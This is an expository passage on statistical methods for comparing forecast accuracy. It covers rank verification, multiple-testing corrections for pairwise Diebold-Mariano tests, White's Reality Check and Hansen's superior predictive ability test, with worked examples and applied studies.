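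Even so, a model that beats every rival can sometimes be declared best without any correction for the number of tests. Suppose first that the evaluator names a model in advance, tests it against each rival at the one-sided 5% level, and declares it best only if every test rejects. If the model is not the best, some rival is at least as good, and a false declaration requires the test against that rival to reject wrongly. That happens at most 5% of the time, however many rivals there are and however their losses are correlated. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The largest of the individual p-values is a valid p-value for the whole claim, a result that *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) credits to Berger.

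Hung and Fithian extend the argument to a winner picked from the same data. In one of their examples, a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, Donald Trump had about 276 supporters and Ted Cruz about 214, with the other candidates further behind. If the two leaders were tied, the number of their combined 490 supporters who backed Trump would be like the number of heads in 490 coin tosses, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.006. Hung and Fithian prove that this one test of the winner against the runner-up is enough to show, at the 5% level, that the winner really leads the whole field.

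The test has to be two-sided because either of two tied candidates could come first, and a one-sided 5% test of whichever is ahead would reject 10% of the time. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) adds that, with two candidates, a one-sided test is enough if the claim is only that the winner is at least as good as the other, because a tie would not make that claim false.

Testing the winner against the runner-up needs no stricter threshold when there are more candidates, because the runner-up among many equally good candidates has also been lucky, and the winner rarely leads it by much. Under the assumptions of the running example, the better-scoring of two equally good forecasts significantly beats the other in 5% of samples, while the winner of five significantly beats the runner-up in only about 0.4%. The test is most likely to find a false difference when two candidates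 tie for best and the others are far behind, which is in effect a comparison of two forecasts.

The proof requires that the candidates be interchangeable apart from their true quality, which for normally distributed averages means equal variances. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, give an example with unequal variances. Most of its five quantities have similar means and tiny variances, but the one with the slightly higher mean has a large variance. When that one falls below the top two, the test of winner against runner-up gives a p-value of about two in a billion and declares the wrong winner. The test's error rate is at least 34.4% instead of 5%. Their replacement test compares the winner with every rival, adjusts each p-value for the fact that the winner came first, and takes the largest, which is 0.42 in the example. It assumes independent quantities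 with known variances.

Forecast losses in the same periods are correlated and usually have unequal variances, so neither result covers an ordinary forecasting table. A cruder rule, which does cover it, is to declare a winner only if it beats every rival at the one-sided level of $0.05/(m-1)$. A false declaration requires one of at most $m-1$ inferior models to beat the true best one. For five candidates, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.24.

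In the running example, the runner-up test is valid under the assumption of equal variances and correlations, because the test depends only on differences between the averages. The two-sided p-value for A against B is 0.21, so the evaluator cannot declare A the best.

This outcome is typical. If the gaps in the table were the true ones, A would be the best model by 0.10, but in a new sample of the same length it would significantly beat B only 24% of the time and all four rivals only 18% of the time. For an 80% chance of significantly beating B, the sample would have to be about five times as long. Longer lists of models usually make matters worse because they are more likely to contain a close rival. If two models tie for best, no model should beat all the others, and a table of pairwise tests cannot report the two as joint winners. The main weakness of the pairwise approach is therefore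 that it seldom identifies a best model. The model confidence set avoids this by returning a group of models when the data cannot single one out.

### How researchers read heat maps

Studies with many models often show the p-values as a heat map, a grid of coloured cells. Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024), in *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, describe the usual construction, in which each pair of models gets two one-sided tests, one in each direction, with a 5% threshold. In the common layout, a coloured cell means that the model on the horizontal axis has significantly lower loss than the model on the vertical axis, so a fully coloured column means that its model beats every other.

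Two one-sided tests at 5% amount to a two-sided test at 10%. Under this convention, B also beats D in the running example, with a statistic of 1.75. With ten equally good models, the chance of falsely finding at least one difference rises from 63% to 83%.

Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) used an even looser significance threshold, 10%, in *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*. They compared 26 models on next-day electricity prices in five European countries during 2024. They added up each model's 24 hourly errors for each day, so every pair of models needed one test in each direction instead of 24. They describe no adjustment for the number of tests. Each country's heat map has 650 cells, so if all the models were equally good, about 65 cells would show a false win.

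Many of the wins in these maps are surely real, since the field includes crude rules such as repeating yesterday's prices. The top of the table is less clear. In Germany the leader was MSTL, a statistical model that separates daily and weekly patterns. It beat 23 of its 25 rivals, all but a regularised regression and the small version of Chronos Bolt, a model pre-trained on many other time series.

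Hornek and colleagues write in their abstract that no pre-trained model statistically outperformed MSTL, but in their results the small Chronos Bolt was significantly better in France. That single rejection at the 10% level could easily be chance, because comparing 17 pre-trained models with MSTL in five countries meant running 85 tests.

A full column does sometimes appear. *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* (2024) applied the Giacomini-White test to forecasts of German electricity prices and found that a combination of neural networks with a model of the energy system was significantly better than every other candidate at the 5% level. But its guide to the heat map wrongly treats a p-value above 0.05 as evidence that the model on the horizontal axis is significantly worse. In the running example, the one-sided p-value for A being better than B is 0.106,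 and for B being better than A it is 0.894. By this rule each would be significantly worse than the other. A large p-value means only that the evidence for the direction tested is weak, and the cell for the opposite direction shows whether there is evidence for the reverse.

Other researchers read a lack of significance as a tie. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025), also on electricity prices, describes three related regression-based models as a statistically tied top tier. None of the three pairs differs significantly, but that alone would not be enough to establish a tie. The claim has some support because the gaps in loss are also close to zero.

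Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri (2026), in *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, compared six ways of choosing the inputs to a price model in six European price areas. That makes 15 pairs of methods in each area and 90 in all. They conclude that BMT, a method that adds one variable at a time, loses no accuracy even though it ends up with about 4 to 8 variables, while two standard methods, lasso and elastic net, keep about 90 to 130.

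Their Finnish results show how a significance threshold can separate models with nearly equal errors. BMT beats elastic net at the 5% level but lasso only at the 10% level, although lasso and elastic net have almost the same mean absolute error (30.0 and 30.2 euros per megawatt-hour, against 29.7 for BMT). In Germany and Spain the test finds no significant difference between BMT and elastic net, and near-equality is plausible because there are 1,461 days of forecasts and the average errors are within 1% of each other. Near-equality is less plausible in France, where BMT's hourly error is almost 6% higher than elastic net's (19.9 against 18.8). Unlike a grid of p-values, a confidence interval for each gap would show how large a loss of accuracy the data can rule out.

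### Using the test to choose a forecast

Some forecasters use the test to choose a model, keeping a simple benchmark unless a more sophisticated rival beats it significantly. Clive Granger, Maxwell King and Halbert White objected in 1995 that choosing models by hypothesis tests favours whichever model the researcher makes the null hypothesis. In the running example, A's statistic of 1.25 against B is too small to be significant, so the rule keeps whichever of the two is the benchmark.

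Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, made a similar case with simulations. He generated series in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous random shock, and fitted three models to 100 observations: an autoregressive model that uses only the previous value, a moving-average model that uses only the previous shock, and a mixed model that uses both. He then made ten one-step forecasts and ran the DM test on the absolute errors. He estimates that a researcher comparing the autoregressive and moving-average models would reach no decision in about 90% of possible cases. Low power explains much of this, because ten forecasts are very few, but his main objection is that a forecaster has to choose a model even when the difference is not significant.

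Kunst also argues that comparing forecast errors on held-back data already penalises needless complexity, because a model with too many coefficients forecasts badly. Adding a significance test penalises complexity a second time. Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, roughly estimate this effect for the Akaike criterion, which alone chooses a larger model over a correct simple one about 14% of the time. Also requiring a 5% test to favour the larger model would reduce that rate to 0.7% if the two decisions were independent. They are related, so the real bias towards the simple model is smaller. Costantini and Kunst add that two forecasts are unlikely to be exactly equally accurate, so there is little reason to assume equality by default.

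Their simulations compared two rules, each over 1,000 artificial series of 100 or 200 observations. In each series, the forecaster makes one-step forecasts from the midpoint through the second-to-last observation, then uses the results to choose a model for forecasting the last one. One rule picks the model with the lower mean squared error. The other picks the autoregressive benchmark unless the mixed model is significantly better at the 5% level.

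The results depended on how the data were generated. When the autoregressive model was a special case of the mixed one, using the test made forecasts worse for almost all parameter values except those where the autoregressive model was true. Even when past shocks had a very strong influence, the rule with the test still chose the autoregressive model in about 20% of series. With more complicated data, where neither model contained the other, the test reduced the error in 34 of 48 cases with 100 observations and raised it in 10. With 200 observations, it reduced the error in 25 cases and raised it in 12.

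Two further designs resembled economic data more closely. In series that imitate US output growth, with different behaviour in recessions and expansions, the two rules performed almost equally well. With 100 observations, the rule with the test gave the better forecast in 122 or 123 series, the rule without it did so about as often, and the forecasts were identical in the rest. In series that imitate British inflation, using the test raised the mean squared error from 0.178 to 0.187 with 100 observations and from 0.180 to 0.182 with 200.

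The evidence is therefore mixed. Kunst's earlier study also found that adding the test usually improved on choosing by lowest squared error, because it favored the autoregressive model, whose forecasts were the most robust. When he made the moving-average model the default instead, the test helped in some cases but did harm where the autoregressive component dominated. The gains came from having a good default, which a forecaster cannot be sure of in advance.

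In the running example, suppose that B is the benchmark, A is the rival, and the true gap between them is 0.10 in one direction or the other, with a standard error of 0.08 for the estimated gap. Choosing the forecast with the lower average loss is a mistake 11% of the time, whichever forecast is better. Keeping B unless A wins significantly is a mistake 76% of the time if A is better, and almost never if B is. The test-based rule therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if the forecaster was at least about 86% sure beforehand that B was better. With that much confidence in the benchmark, or if replacing it would be expensive, it is reasonable to wait for a significant result. Otherwise, it is better to choose the forecast with the lower average loss, even if the test does not reject.

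## Adjusting the p-values of many pairwise tests

With five equally good forecasts, uncorrected tests at the 5% level find at least one false difference in 29% of samples. The simplest remedy is to keep the table of pairwise tests and require stronger evidence to call any two forecasts different. Several such corrections need only the p-values, so a reader can apply them to a published table without the underlying losses.

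### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten pairs and a 5% level, the evaluator rejects equal accuracy only if the p-value is at most 0.005, which requires a DM statistic above 2.81 in absolute value instead of 1.96. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most ten times 0.005, or 5%.

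Sture Holm's 1979 method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the running example, the pairs A–E, B–E, A–D and C–E pass. The procedure stops at A–C, whose p-value of 0.046 is above the threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Although the thresholds become milder, the probability of any false rejection is still at most 5%. Suppose $k$ of the null hypotheses are true. Just before the first false rejection, all $k$ remain unrejected, so the threshold is at most $0.05/k$. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the $k$ true hypotheses to have a p-value below $0.05/k$, and by Bonferroni's argument this happens at most 5% of the time.

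The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. With $n$ tests, the evaluator finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/n$, and rejects the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values. If all ten equalities were true, a cut-off of 0.02 would produce 0.2 false rejections on average. Four rejections at that cut-off therefore imply that about 5% of them are false. In the example, the procedure rejects four hypotheses, because the fourth p-value, 0.0027, is below 0.02, while the fifth and sixth, both 0.046, exceed their limits of 0.025 and 0.030, and the later ones exceed theirs by more.

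An adjusted p-value is the lowest error rate at which the procedure would still reject the pair.

| Pair | DM statistic | Unadjusted p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–E | 5.00 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| B–E | 3.75 | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| A–D | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| C–E | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| A–C | 2.00 | 0.046 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.076 |
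| D–E | 2.00 | 0.046 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.076 |
| B–D | 1.75 | 0.080 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| A–B | 1.25 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| C–D | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| B–C | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

All three corrections find the same four differences significant at the 5% level, but not A–C or D–E. They give different results once the list includes poor models. Suppose the evaluator adds five very poor forecasts, each clearly different from all the others, which raises the number of pairs to 45. Bonferroni's threshold falls to 0.0011, and A–D and C–E are no longer significant. Holm's method first rejects equal accuracy for the 35 pairs that involve a very poor forecast, then keeps the same four differences as before. With these 35 extra rejections, the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the 41st p-value is 0.0456, just high enough to make A–C and D–E significant, even though the original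 forecasts have not changed.

### Pairs that share a forecast

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid however the tests depend on one another, because adding up the tests' chances of false rejection allows for the worst case, in which no two false rejections occur in the same sample. In a pairwise table, false rejections often occur together. With five equally good forecasts and the example's equal correlations, Bonferroni's true family-wise error rate is therefore 4.0% rather than the permitted 5%. The gap grows when some candidates are close copies. If ten forecasts consist of five near-identical pairs, only about 15 of their 45 statistics differ much from one another, but Bonferroni still corrects for all 45.

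Dependence between tests affects whether the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds. Benjamini and Hochberg proved it for independent tests, and Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which a larger p-value for a true null hypothesis makes larger values of the others more likely. Pairwise DM tests do not fit that condition neatly. In the example, the gaps A−B and A−C have a correlation of +½, while A−B and B−C have a correlation of −½, and no choice of signs makes all the correlations among three models positive.

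*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproves statisticians' long-held belief that the procedure controls the false discovery rate for two-sided tests of normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. In its counterexample, which the language model GPT-5.6 Pro found, a common factor pushes the statistics of the true null hypotheses away from zero at the same time as it makes real effects easier to detect. The extra correct rejections loosen the threshold just when false ones are most likely, and the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% at a nominal 1%. The excess is tiny, and the counterexample is not a table of pairwise differences, so it is only weak evidence against using the procedure for forecast comparison, but it rules out a general proof that the procedure works under any correlations.

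Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides the level by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$, which is 2.93 for ten tests, and still yields four rejections in the running example. Corradi and Distaso (2010), in *Multiple forecast model evaluation*, point out that the false discovery rate is an average over samples, so the share of false rejections in any one table can be quite different.

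### Resampling the whole table

An evaluator who has the models' losses for each period can use a block bootstrap to estimate the dependence among the tests instead of guarding against the worst case.

1. Draw a block bootstrap sample and recompute the average loss differential of every pair.
2. Subtract each pair's original average differential, so that the artificial data obey the null hypothesis, and divide by the standard error.
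3. Record the largest absolute statistic in the table, and repeat some thousands of times.
4. Use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the critical value, and reject every pair that exceeds it.
5. Repeat the calculation with only the remaining pairs, until there are no new rejections.

A pair's adjusted p-value in the first round is the share of resamples whose maximum is at least as large as the pair's own statistic. Without dividing by the standard error in the second step, the noisiest pair would determine the critical value for all of them. The lecture slides *The StepM Proceedure, Model Confidence Set and False Discovery Rate Control* (2014) describe Holm's method and the stepwise bootstrap as counterparts, with Holm's method assuming worst-case dependence and the bootstrap using the dependence in the data. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed the stepwise bootstrap for tests against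 a benchmark.

The assumptions of the running example make the bootstrap unnecessary, because the range formula behind the 29% figure also gives the 95th percentile of the largest statistic. It is 2.73, only slightly below Bonferroni's 2.81. (Nemenyi's test, for comparisons over many series, uses the same range distribution.) The gap is larger with the five sets of twins, where Bonferroni requires 3.26 and resampling about 2.94 at most. Richard (2023), in *Model Confidence Sets in Multivariate Systems*, recommends bootstrapped critical values because they avoid an adjustment of the level that reduces power. The bootstrap is still weak in short, strongly dependent samples.

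### Equalities that constrain one another

Shaffer (1986), in *Modified Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedures*, gained further power by using the logical relations among the hypotheses. Among three models, the number of true pairwise equalities can be 0, 1 or 3 but never 2, because two equalities imply the third. Once evaluators have rejected one equality, at most one of the other two can be true, so they can test each at the full significance level.

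Suppose the candidates were only A, C and D, with p-values of 0.0027 for A–D, 0.046 for A–C and 0.32 for C–D. Holm's method rejects A–D at 0.05/3 but does not reject A–C, whose p-value is above the next threshold, 0.05/2. Shaffer's method compares A–C with 0.05 instead and rejects it. The proof is the same as for Holm's method, because at the first false rejection the threshold is still at most 0.05 divided by the number of true hypotheses.

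With five models, the number of true equalities can only be 0 to 4, 6 or 10. After one rejection it is at most 6, which happens when four models tie and one differs, so the second test uses 0.05/6 where Holm's uses 0.05/9. Shaffer's more powerful version also considers which pairs the evaluator has rejected. After the four rejections in the example, at most four equalities can still hold, with A, B and C tied and D tied with E. The threshold for A–C is then 0.0125, which is higher than Holm's 0.0083 but still far below the p-value of 0.046. Also using the joint distribution of the statistics lowers the critical value slightly, from 2.50 to 2.46, but the A–C statistic is only 2.00, so the test still doesn't reject equality. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives the general justification for such combinations, which is that each new round of tests may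 assume that all earlier rejections were correct.

Shaffer's method requires finding the largest number of remaining equalities that can be true together. This is hard to do by hand even for five to ten models, which has limited the method's use. Donoghue's *Implementing Shaffer's multiple comparison procedure for a large number of groups* provides an algorithm and applies it to 11 methods of cluster analysis. Bonferroni rejects 43 of the 55 equalities. Holm's method would then divide the significance level by the 12 that remain, but Shaffer's divides it by 8, because at most 8 of the 12 can be true together.

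### Corrections in forecasting studies

*Sentiment-Aware Stock Price Prediction with Transformer and LLM-Generated Formulaic Alpha* (2025) applies Holm's adjustment to its pairwise DM tests, while *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* states that it makes no correction.

A study of stock volatility shows how much it matters which tests are corrected together. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, asked whether news sentiment improves forecasts for eleven US stocks at three horizons. They compared ten models with HAR, a standard regression of volatility on its own past, for each of the 33 combinations of stock and horizon and under two loss functions. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to these 660 DM tests and 132 tests of a variant for nested models as one family of 792. They kept 12,210 further pairwise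 comparisons in a separate file and based no conclusions on them.

Under the study's main loss function, adding the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, lowered HAR's average loss in 18 of the 33 combinations. After the correction, 8 of these improvements were significant, and the version with the VIX was significantly worse in 11 other combinations. Adding news text lowered the loss in only two combinations, and both improvements were significant after the correction. Because their volatility measure averages over 252 trading days, Lis and colleagues then replaced the short bandwidth in the standard error with one of about a year, and neither improvement remained significant. The short bandwidth had made the p-values too small, which a correction for the number of tests does not fix.

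One of their models, which combines other forecasts, was a real example of the hopeless forecasts above. Its predictions were nearly constant, and its average loss at the one-day horizon was 0.44, against 0.0003 for HAR. It added 66 tests, many with very small p-values. If those 66 were the only rejections so far, the limit for the next p-value would be 0.0042, some sixty times Bonferroni's. Lis and colleagues acknowledge the problem but keep the tests because they had fixed the family before looking at the results. That seems right, since dropping a model after seeing its results is also a way of choosing the threshold.

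### Keeping every model that no rival beats

Because the correction controls the family-wise error rate, the evaluator can be 95% confident that all four differences in the example are real: A forecasts better than D and E, and B and C forecast better than E. But these differences do not identify a best model, and the groups still overlap. A, B and C do not differ significantly from one another, and neither do B, C and D, or D and E. The correction has enlarged the groups, since the differences between A and C and between D and E were significant before it.

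One way to turn the list into such a statement is to keep every model that no other model significantly beats. Here A beats D and E, so the rule keeps A, B and C. Without the correction, A would also beat C, leaving only A and B. The rule always keeps at least one model, because no model can significantly beat the one with the lowest average loss.

With Bonferroni's thresholds the rule has uniform coverage, meaning that the result contains the whole best set with at least 95% probability. The rule can drop a member of the best set only if some model that is no better significantly beats it. Ten two-sided tests at 0.005 are equivalent to twenty one-sided tests at 0.0025, one for each direction of each pair, so the chance of any such error is at most 5%. Pointwise coverage, which protects each member of the best set singly, requires a critical value of only 2.24 because each model faces only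 four rivals. With this value the rule again keeps A, B and C. Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds guarantee neither kind of coverage, because they allow some false rejections, and one of these may remove the best model.

Corradi and Distaso propose the same rule with a critical value of $\sqrt{2\ln\ln P}$, where $P$ is the number of periods. As the sample grows, the probabilities of dropping a best model and of keeping an inferior one both go to zero. This guarantee is for samples far larger than any forecaster has. With 400 periods the critical value is 1.89, which is less strict than an uncorrected 5% test, and the rule would drop C. Even with a million periods it is only 2.29.

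Uniform coverage reduces power. If the gaps in the example were the true ones, A would significantly beat D in 85% of new samples without a correction and in 58% with Bonferroni's. With 100 models, there are 4,950 pairs, and Bonferroni requires a statistic of about 4.4. Of the five original models, the rule would then be certain to remove only E, and D would stay with A, B and C unless one of the added models beat it.

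## Testing one benchmark against all rivals

Often one forecast serves as the benchmark, such as the model a central bank already uses or a no-change rule that any new model should beat. If the evaluator names the benchmark before looking at the results, five forecasts, including the benchmark, require four comparisons instead of ten. Each comparison needs only a one-sided test, because the question is only whether the rival is better. But the list of rivals can be very long, and the best performer on a long list will look good even if it has no skill.

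### Data snooping

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) defines data snooping as using the same data more than once for inference or model selection, and compares it to an old swindle. A newsletter writer tells half of a large mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who received the correct forecast. If the list starts with 1,024 readers, 32 will have seen five correct forecasts in a row, and some may pay for the sixth. Researchers who try hundreds of models on the same historical data and report the best can fool themselves in the same way.

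White accepts that economists can hardly avoid snooping, because they usually have only one history to work with. His aim is a p-value that allows for the search. Let $L_{0,t}$ be the benchmark's loss in period $t$, and let

$$d_{k,t} = L_{0,t}-L_{k,t}$$

be the gain from using rival $k$ instead. With $\mu_k$ for the expected gain of rival $k$ and $K$ rivals in all, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \max_{k=1,\dots,K}\mu_k \le 0,$$

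which means that no rival has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. Statisticians call this a composite null because many different situations satisfy it. It holds if every rival ties with the benchmark, and it also holds if every rival is far worse.

### White's Reality Check

The test statistic is the largest average gain, scaled by the square root of the number of periods:

$$V=\max_k \sqrt n\,\bar d_k.$$

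To judge whether $V$ is surprisingly large, the evaluator needs its distribution under the null hypothesis, which depends on the unknown $\mu_k$. White sets every $\mu_k$ to zero, the case under the null in which a lucky rival is most likely to be mistaken for a better model. A test that rejects at most 5% of the time in that case also rejects at most 5% of the time in every other case the null allows.

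Even with the means fixed at zero, the maximum of many correlated normal variables has no convenient formula, so White simulates it with a block bootstrap whose blocks have random lengths. For each artificial sample, the computer calculates

$$V^*=\max_k \sqrt n\,(\bar d^{\,*}_k-\bar d_k),$$

where $\bar d^{\,*}_k$ is the rival's average gain in that sample. As in resampling a pairwise table, subtracting $\bar d_k$ centres the artificial gains at zero, where the null hypothesis puts them. Without this step the artificial maxima would usually be as large as $V$ itself, and the test would almost never reject. The p-value is the share of artificial samples in which $V^*$ exceeds $V$.

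White also describes a version that estimates the covariance matrix of all the gains and draws normal variables from it. With 3,654 rivals, that matrix has over 13 million entries. The bootstrap instead requires only the largest value so far in the real data and in each artificial sample, so a researcher can add one model at a time and update the p-value after each. Other researchers can continue the search from those stored maxima if they use the same random draws. The p-value accounts only for the models in the calculation, so it will be too small if a researcher tried fifty others and left them out.

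White's illustration uses daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. He took 29 technical indicators, such as momentum and moving averages, and fitted a regression for every combination of three, which gives the 3,654 models. The benchmark was a constant. Over 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994, the best model had a root mean squared error of 0.006373, against 0.006410 for the benchmark. The p-value was 0.11 when the best model was tested as though it were the only one, and the Reality Check p-value was 0.37.

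Corradi and Distaso note that the theory requires at least one rival that neither contains the benchmark as a special case nor is a special case of it. This illustration does not meet that condition, because all 3,654 regressions include a constant and so contain the benchmark. Estimating three useless coefficients makes a forecast worse, so the test is probably too cautious here, and the p-value of 0.37 may make pure luck look more plausible than it is.

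### How poor rivals weaken the test

In the running example, with its equal variances and correlations, a formula can replace the bootstrap. The statistician Charles Dunnett tabulated critical values for comparing several treatments with one control, and the same values apply to several forecasts and one benchmark. For four rivals the one-sided 5% critical value $c$ solves

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(z)\,\big[\Phi(\sqrt2\,c-z)\big]^4\,dz=0.95,$$

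where $z$ stands for the benchmark's own sampling error. When the benchmark is unlucky, $z$ is large and all four rivals look good together. The solution is 2.16. A single rival would need only 1.645, and four tests with a Bonferroni correction would need 2.24.

Let C be the benchmark. A beats it by two standard errors, which is below the critical value of 2.16, so the evaluator does not reject the hypothesis that C is at least as good as all its rivals. If A and B had been the only rivals, the critical value would have been 1.92 and the evaluator would have rejected the hypothesis. D and E both did worse than C, so they provide no evidence that any model beats it, but including them raises the critical value enough to prevent rejection. With 95 more very poor rivals, the critical value would rise to about 3.05, and the evaluator would not reject the hypothesis even with D as the benchmark,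 although A beats D by three standard errors.

Adding poor models weakens the test because it assumes that every expected gain is zero. Under that assumption, a forecast that lost badly has as good a chance as any other of producing the largest gain by luck. Corradi and Distaso point out that a researcher could push the test's power to zero by adding enough poor models. This is a practical danger wherever software generates the list of models, and it gives anyone who wants to defend a benchmark an easy way to do so.

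### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

In 2005 Peter Hansen proposed two changes to the Reality Check. One is to divide each average gain by its standard error before taking the maximum, which statisticians call studentising:

$$T=\max\Big[\max_k \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d_k}{\hat\omega_k},\ 0\Big],$$

where $\hat\omega_k^2$ estimates the long-run variance of the gain. The zero covers cases in which no rival does better than the benchmark in the sample.

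An example of Hansen's, reproduced in the lecture slides *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* (2014), shows the benefit of studentising. One rival is no better than the benchmark, and its scaled average gain has a standard deviation of 2. A second rival is better by 2 units, with a standard deviation of 1. Without studentising, the first rival's large chance gains raise the critical value to about 3.3, which the second rival rarely reaches, and the test detects the improvement about 15% of the time. With studentising, the critical value is about 1.95 and the test detects the improvement about 53% of the time. Hansen acknowledges that the original statistic can be more powerful, for example when all the gains have the same variance. Real forecasts seldom meet that condition.

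His other change deals with poor rivals. In place of zero, the simulated gains of each rival have a centre $\hat\mu_k$ that depends on the data:

$$T^*=\max\Big[\max_k\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar d^{\,*}_k-\bar d_k+\hat\mu_k)}{\hat\omega_k},\ 0\Big].$$

The recommended choice is

$$\hat\mu_k^{\text{consistent}}=\begin{cases}\bar d_k & \text{if } \sqrt n\,\bar d_k/\hat\omega_k\le-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

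A rival that trails the benchmark by more than the threshold keeps its negative average, so it rarely has the highest value in an artificial sample. All other rivals stay at zero. The threshold comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its expected value as data accumulate. In a large enough sample, a rival as good as the benchmark stays above the threshold and a worse one falls below it. With 400 periods, the threshold is −1.89.

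Hansen's test keeps every rival but reduces the influence of those that are clearly poor. Leaving out every rival with a negative average gain would be simpler, but the test would then reject too often, because a rival that is truly as accurate as the benchmark has a negative average about half the time. Hansen complained that others had misquoted an earlier version of his article as "discarding the poor models".

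Two other centres give bounds on the p-value:

$$\hat\mu_k^{\text{lower}}=\min(\bar d_k,0),\qquad \hat\mu_k^{\text{upper}}=0.$$

The upper p-value assumes that every rival is as accurate as the benchmark, as White's test does. The lower one assumes that each rival that did worse than the benchmark in the sample is truly worse by the observed amount, and it is too small even in large samples. A wide gap between the two suggests that the list contains poor models.

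With C as the benchmark and 400 periods, A and B have positive gains, so all three versions of the test centre them at zero. D trails C by one standard error and E by three. The upper version centres D and E at zero too, giving a p-value of 0.072. The consistent version moves only E away from zero, because E trails by more than 1.89 standard errors, giving 0.058. The lower version moves both D and E, giving 0.042. At the 5% level, an evaluator would reject C with the lower p-value and keep it with the other two. According to the slides, studentising matters most in practice, and the choice of centre becomes important for large collections of automatically generated rules.

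### Which rivals beat the benchmark

A rejection establishes that at least one rival beats the benchmark, and the rival with the largest statistic clearly does. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's 2005 procedure identifies any others that do. It is the stepwise bootstrap described earlier for pairwise tables, with one test for each rival, and it keeps the family-wise error rate within 5% for the same reason Holm's method does.

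With E as the benchmark, the four statistics are 5.00 for A, 3.75 for B, 3.00 for C and 2.00 for D. In the first step, A, B and C exceed the critical value of 2.16. With only D left, the critical value falls to 1.645, and D exceeds it too. The evaluator can be 95% confident that all four beat E. The corrected table of all ten pairs showed no significant difference between D and E, because its correction had to cover false differences in every pair and in both directions.

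That gain depends on naming E beforehand. If an evaluator picks E because it came last, the critical values no longer apply, because the same data chose the benchmark. With D as the benchmark, the procedure stops sooner. A's statistic of 3.00 exceeds the first critical value, but in the second step B's 1.75 is below the new critical value of 2.06.

### Does anything beat GARCH(1,1)?

In 2005, Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde applied such a test to 330 models of financial volatility. Their benchmark was GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and the size of today's surprise in returns. For exchange rates, they found no evidence that any other model was better. For IBM shares, models that let volatility rise more after bad news than after good news clearly beat the benchmark.

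Nobody observes volatility directly, so the evaluator has to score each forecast against an estimate made from prices, and the choice of estimate affects the result. *Replicating Hansen & Lunde (2005)*, a worked example for the R package forecastdom, uses 254 trading days from June 1999 to May 2000. With an estimate based on prices every five minutes, 187 of the 329 rivals had a lower mean squared error than the benchmark, GARCH(1,1), and the p-value for the test against all rivals together was 0.073. The software's output describes the null hypothesis as the benchmark being superior to all competitors, which is too strong, because a benchmark can pass the test even when more than half its rivals have lower errors.

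The example repeats the test with eight estimates of volatility. Three of them, based on prices every one or two minutes, gave p-values of 0.020, 0.021 and 0.034, so the test rejected GARCH(1,1) at the 5% level. Four others gave 0.051 to 0.076. These seven p-values all lie between 0.02 and 0.08, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from where the 5% line falls. The last estimate, the squared daily return, gave 0.80, although 257 rivals did better than the benchmark on average. It is a very noisy measure, and the result shows how much noise in the measured outcome can reduce power. The package reports a test statistic of 40.5 for the five-minute estimate, which is far too large for a studentised maximum with a p-value of 0.073, so the example may be using raw gains and have less power than Hansen's test should.

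### Does any economist have superior skill?

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020), in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, applied tests of this kind to Bloomberg's surveys of professional forecasters. The surveys covered 14 US variables, including inflation, unemployment and payrolls, and between 38 and 153 firms forecast each one shortly before its official release. The two benchmarks were a regression of each variable on its previous value and the unweighted average of all the forecasts in the survey. They tested at the 10% level because their simulations found that the studentised test rejected less often than it should.

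On average across the variables, 86 of 121 firms were significantly better than the regression in individual tests, and 49 remained so after the correction for testing so many firms. No firm was significantly better than the survey average on this measure, while 79 were significantly worse in individual tests and 36 in the corrected test.

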